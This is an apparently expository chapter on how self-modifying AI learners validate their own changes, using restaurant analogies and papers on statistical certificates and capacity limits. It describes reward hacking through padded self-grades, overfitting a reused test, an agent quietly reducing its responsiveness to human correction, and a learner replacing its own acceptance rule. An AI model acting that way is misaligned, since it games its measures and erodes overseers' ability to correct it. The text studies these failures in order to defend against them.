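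On day 300, the diner's average is 1.2 since they began eating only at new restaurants and (370 − 100)/200 = 1.35 since they began reading reviews. Because 1.2 is lower than 1.35, they stop eating only at new restaurants. They then compare 1.35 with their lifetime average of 370/300, or 1.23, and keep reading reviews because 1.35 is higher.

The result can depend on when the check happens. Suppose the diner had waited until day 500 to check, and the new restaurants had led them to favourites that gave 2 a day from day 301. Their average would be 520/300 = 1.73 since they started trying new restaurants and 670/400 = 1.68 since they started reading reviews, so they would keep both habits. The algorithm therefore credits a change with later improvements that it made possible. But the learner's own policy can control when checks happen, so a harmful change may last longer if it also postpones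 the next check.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm on a learner that searched for programs to steer through a maze. Whenever a program reached a goal, the learner made that program's instructions more likely in later searches. It had to reach four goals at first and eventually seven. With its best learning rate, the learner needed 1.82 million steps over the whole experiment, and adding the algorithm reduced this to 0.87 million. With the algorithm, which could undo changes, the learner ended with 63 changes in force, compared with 996 without it. At one point, the learner's changes had made the simplest program that reached the fifth goal too likely. A long time passed without enough new reward, so the algorithm undid some changes, which made the sixth goal easier to find.

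In another experiment, the learner could also change how it modified itself. It learned to compute a complicated formula, making about 500,000 modifications along the way, of which only about 200 survived. It soon began modifying itself much more often, then did so less once there was little left to learn.

The algorithm's only evidence about each change is how much reward followed it. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski discusses an earlier version and imagines an agent that responds to a rough period by getting amnesia and going back to how it thought before the trouble began. He also says the method fails completely in any environment modified by subtracting the time from each reward, so that rewards keep falling whatever the learner does.

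Suppose each step's number is subtracted from its reward. A good change at step 100 raises the original reward from 1 to 2 per step, and the learner checks at step 200. Its average reward over its whole life is 1.5 minus the average step number of 100.5, or −99. Its average since the change is 2 − 150.5 = −148.5. The learner undoes the change because the second average is lower, even though the change added 1 to the reward at every step, as it would have without the subtraction.

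More generally, the average reward after a change at time s has to exceed the lifetime average by s/2, measured before the subtraction. If the original rewards always lie between 0 and 1, no improvement can be larger than 1, so no change made after the second step can survive a later check. Demski points out that AIXI, an idealised planner that considers every computable model of its environment, would not have this problem. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that their algorithm makes little sense where reward constantly decreases.

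Rewards don't have to be positive, though. In an experiment with three agents that chased one another, each gained 1 for catching its prey and lost 1 for being caught. Each agent's task got harder as the others learned, but all three still built lists of surviving changes by reducing their losses.

The opposite trend can lead a learner to keep bad changes. Suppose every restaurant in the city improves by 0.01 a day, and on day 100 the diner adopts a habit that lowers their enjoyment by 0.3. On day 200, the trend makes their average enjoyment since the change 0.5 higher than their lifetime average, while the habit makes it only 0.15 lower, so they keep the habit. To remove the effect of the trend, they would have to compare the old and new habits over the same period, for example by tossing a coin each day to choose between them. That works for habits with immediate effects, but not for ones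 whose benefits take months to appear.

### How many trials a gain needs

Suppose a learner can test its old and new versions on fresh tasks, and each task ends in success or failure. The old version succeeds with probability p and the new one with probability p′. A reasonable test might accept a useless change 5 per cent of the time and a real improvement 80 per cent of the time. Each version then needs about

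n = 6.2 × [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p′ − p)²

tasks. The number grows quickly as the gain gets smaller, because halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of tasks.

| Success rate | Tasks for each version |
|---|---|
| From 50 to 60 per cent | About 300 |
| From 50 to 55 per cent | About 1,230 |
| From 50 to 51 per cent | About 31,000 |

Someone who eats out every night would need more than six years to confirm that a new way of choosing restaurants had raised their share of good meals from 50 to 55 per cent.

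Giving both versions the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose the new version succeeds where the old one fails on 7.5 per cent of tasks, and fails where the old one succeeds on 2.5 per cent. The gain is still 5 points, but tasks on which both versions do equally well no longer add noise, so about 250 tasks are enough to detect it. The system that tested the weight-editing agent has this advantage because it used 256 hidden tasks under matching random conditions.

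These figures assume that the learner tests one change once. Suppose it proposes 100 useless changes and scores each on 1,000 tasks, where every version has a 50% chance of success. Luck alone will give the scores a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, and the best of the 100 will look about 4 points better than it is. This is maximisation bias again. The remedy, which resembles double Q-learning, is to choose the change using one set of tasks and score it on a fresh set.

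The learner can do even more damage if it keeps using the same test. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the learner sees only its total score. It starts with random answers, reverses one at a time, and keeps each reversal that raises its score. After at most 1,000 attempts it has a perfect score but has learned nothing about any other question.

Fresh tasks for every proposal would prevent this, but mistakes can still accumulate. If each test accepts a useless change 5 per cent of the time, the chance of accepting at least one of 20 useless changes is 64 per cent. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate of improvement. It separates the search for changes from the test that confirms them, and limits the risk of mistakes over the learner's whole history.

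One simple way to keep the total risk of wrongly accepting an update from exceeding 5 per cent is to allow a 2.5 per cent risk on the first test and halve it on each later one. By the twentieth test, the allowed risk is about one in 21 million, and the test needs about six times as many tasks as one that allows a 5 per cent risk. Wu and colleagues describe the choice of how much risk to allow as a trade-off between wrong acceptances, missed improvements and the resources used for testing.

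### Reusing a test safely

A learner can reuse a test set if the range of versions it might try is limited in advance. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out the necessary limit in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (originally titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*).

The **capacity** of a family of models is the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way. For example, one family contains every rule that labels a restaurant good if it charges more than some amount and bad otherwise. Some of these rules label a given restaurant good and others label it bad. But if two restaurants charge different prices, none of the rules labels the cheaper one good and the more expensive one bad, so the family's capacity is 1.

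Standard learning theory guarantees that if a family of models has finite capacity, a learner with enough data will find nearly the best model in it, whatever process produces the data. Wang and colleagues show that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if all the models it could reach, taken together, have finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough. For example, a version that consists of one fixed list of predictions has zero capacity, but a learner that can switch to any such list can fit any data, including pure noise.

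Their **two-gate rule** accepts a change only if the new model belongs to a family of limited capacity, chosen beforehand, and also satisfies

measured error of new model ≤ measured error of old model − (2ε + τ)

Here ε is the most by which any measured error in the family is likely to be wrong, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. Suppose ε is 2 points, τ is 1 point, and the old model's measured error is 30 per cent. The new model is accepted only if its measured error is 25 per cent or less. Even if the test overstated the old model's error by 2 points and understated the new model's by 2 points, the true errors would be 28 and 27 per cent, which is still a real improvement. Each accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least 1 point, so if the learner starts at a true error of 30 per cent and the best model in the family has an error of 20 per cent, it can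 accept at most ten changes.

The same test set works for every proposal because ε covers the whole family at once. For a finite family of N models, a standard bound gives 95 per cent confidence that every measured error is within ε of the truth if the number of tasks is at least

n = ln(40N) / (2ε²)

With ε at 2 points, the test requires about 4,600 tasks for one model and about 21,900 for a million possible models, less than five times as many. But the learner that reversed its answers one by one could reach any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ answer sheets on 1,000 questions. The formula then gives an ε of 59 points, which makes the test useless.

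The learner must fix the family and both thresholds before it gets the test results. If it uses those results to adjust them, it needs new data or a method designed for repeated use of the same data.

Wang and colleagues' experiments are small. One used artificial data and five runs. The learner considered increasingly complex models, up to polynomials of degree 30, with 150 examples for training and 60 for deciding whether to accept a change. Its error on separate data reached 0.409 when it accepted any more complex model that fitted the training data at least as well, compared with 0.350 under the two-gate rule. The capacity limit was 31, so the improvement may have come mostly from requiring a lower measured error. The later version of the paper leaves the experiments out.

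In practice, large neural networks often do well even though their capacity is far too great for such guarantees. Wang and colleagues agree that these networks can work, but argue that a learner which keeps expanding its range of models may lose the guarantee without any sign of trouble in its latest test.

Wang and colleagues also require that the learner either can't alter the gates or can alter them only in ways that keep the same limit on capacity. Someone still has to ensure this, because a learner that could replace the rule for accepting changes would again be judging the new rule by the old one.

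### Gains on failures and losses on successes

A learner usually looks for improvements where it has failed, and may not notice that it has become worse at tasks it could already do. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* studies agents that modify the software around a fixed language model, and gives a condition under which a change helps overall despite such losses.

Write Z for the agent's present failure rate, and L for what the change adds to its average reward through better results on tasks it fails. On tasks where it now succeeds, suppose the expected reward changes by δ on average, counting rises and falls alike. In the worst case, all of these changes are falls, so

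overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × δ

Suppose an agent fails 40 per cent of its tasks. A modification raises the expected reward on those tasks by 0.15, which adds L = 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 to the expected reward across all tasks. If the modification changes the expected reward on the remaining tasks by at most 0.05 on average, the loss there is at most 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the expected reward across all tasks rises by at least 0.03.

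In practice the agent has to estimate these quantities, so the paper's validation rule also subtracts the possible error in each. Suppose the estimates of L and δ might each be wrong by 0.01, and the estimate of Z by 0.02. The guaranteed gain falls to

0.06 − 0.01 − 0.62 × 0.06 = 0.013

which is still enough to accept the modification. After accepting one, the agent needs new reference data, because its own failures and successes have changed. The paper proves that the guaranteed gains from successive modifications add up, provided that the total risk of a wrong estimate stays small.

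The rule is cautious in an odd way. It counts any change on previously successful tasks as a possible loss, so an agent could reject a modification that improved every one of them. It also stops working as the agent gets close to perfect. If the failure rate is 10 per cent, δ is 0.05 and the combined allowance for estimation errors is 0.02, the rule can't approve anything once the average reward reaches

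1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.935

Measuring the actual losses from each modification raises this ceiling, but smaller gains take more evaluation to confirm.

No test can help if the agent never proposes a good change. If 2 per cent of its proposals are good, a batch of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one, so the agent has at most that chance of adopting one. When an agent stops improving, its designers can check whether it has stopped proposing good changes or is rejecting them for lack of evidence. The scheme assumes that the reward measures what users want and that the test tasks resemble the tasks users will bring.

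### Testing whether the learner can still learn

An update can pass every performance test and still make the learner harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* calls a self-modifying agent **teachable** if, after any changes it is allowed to make, it can still take in new information from people and use it in its decisions. The paper gives the example of a learner that responds to both task success and human correction. If the learner gradually gives correction less weight, it may keep improving at the task while people lose their influence over it.

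Suppose a diner moves their estimate of a restaurant a fifth of the way towards each new rating, then cuts this learning rate to a fiftieth. The change doesn't alter any existing estimate, so a test of where the diner eats that evening would show no difference. But after ten consistent ratings, the old rate would leave 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰) of an error uncorrected, while the new rate would leave 82 per cent (0.98¹⁰).

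As one remedy, the paper proposes testing learning directly by giving the agent a batch of corrections and measuring how much it changes. A tester could teach the old and new versions of the agent the same new fact, then check whether each applies it to cases outside the lesson. The paper also suggests reserving some of the agent's capacity for later corrections so that ordinary training can't use it up.

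Such a test would catch the diner who dismisses all bad meals at a favourite restaurant, but only if the tester included a few bad meals there. An agent could accept every correction in the test and still resist other kinds, so the tester has to guess which corrections will matter later.

### When the learner marks its own work

Rewards and correct answers from outside can be expensive, so some methods let the learner supply them. In **self-agreement training**, a language model answers each question many times, and the training program rewards the answers that match the most common one. This can work because right answers match each other, while random mistakes often differ, so a match can be evidence that an answer is right.

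But a model's answers can also agree when they are wrong. Suppose the model usually gives the right answer on 60 per cent of questions, and usually gives one particular wrong answer on each of the others. Training then teaches it to give its most common answer to each question every time.

| | Easier questions (60%) | Harder questions (40%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 70% | 30% | 54% |
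| Matching the most common answer before training | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| Right after training | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Matching the most common answer after training | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training has raised the model's accuracy by 6 points and its reward by 34. The model no longer gives the right answers it used to give to harder questions, and those were the answers it might have learned from. It could still improve if practice on easier questions taught it something about the harder ones, but that has not happened in this example.

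A model that answers "7" to every question would also agree with itself every time. It would earn the maximum reward, so the reward can't correct training that drifts in that direction. Questions with known answers can reveal the drift, as long as nobody uses them for training. By the formula for trials, about eight questions for each version would usually be enough to detect a collapse from 60 to 10 per cent accuracy, while confirming the original gain from 54 to 60 per cent would take about 840 for each version. Designers can therefore use a small answer key to decide when to stop training, even if it is far too small to train on or to measure modest gains.

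In **self-rewarding training**, the model grades its own answers and then learns to write more like the ones it graded highest. Suppose its grade is the answer's true quality plus half a point for every unnecessary paragraph. An answer with a quality of 6 and four unnecessary paragraphs gets an 8 and beats a concise answer with a quality of 7. The model will learn to pad its answers, and its average grade will go up while the quality of its answers goes down.

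The grades are even harder to interpret if each round of training also changes how the model grades. A rise from 7 to 8 might come from better answers or from more lenient grading. Using the same unchanged judge for every round would remove this ambiguity, but not the preference for padding. Addressing that preference requires comparing the grades with an independent measure of quality.

Self-preference causes a similar problem when a model chooses between its own answers and another model's, then trains on the winners. If it picks its own answer in 40 per cent of the cases where that answer is worse, it misses that share of its chances to learn from a better one. A training log that records only the winners won't show these missed chances. An independent judge would help, but a copy of the same model may make many of the same mistakes.

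### Approval that comes from training

The same difficulty arises when developers train a model on a description of good values and then ask whether it agrees with them. The model's agreement may show only that the training worked. Suppose that 95 per cent of models approve of the values they were trained on when those values are good, and 90 per cent do when the values are bad. If the developers initially think their values are as likely to be good as bad, the model's approval should raise their confidence that the values are good only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

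An objection would be better evidence. Under the same assumptions, a model trained on bad values is twice as likely to object, so an objection should lower the developers' confidence to 33 per cent. The model's reasons may matter even more, because people can check whether it has found a contradiction or a false claim without trusting its values.

Developers could also train several copies of a model on different sets of values and ask each copy to assess every set. If every copy prefers the set it was trained on, its preference is a product of the training. If the copies agree about a flaw in one set, their agreement is stronger evidence, although they may still share a bias from the original model.
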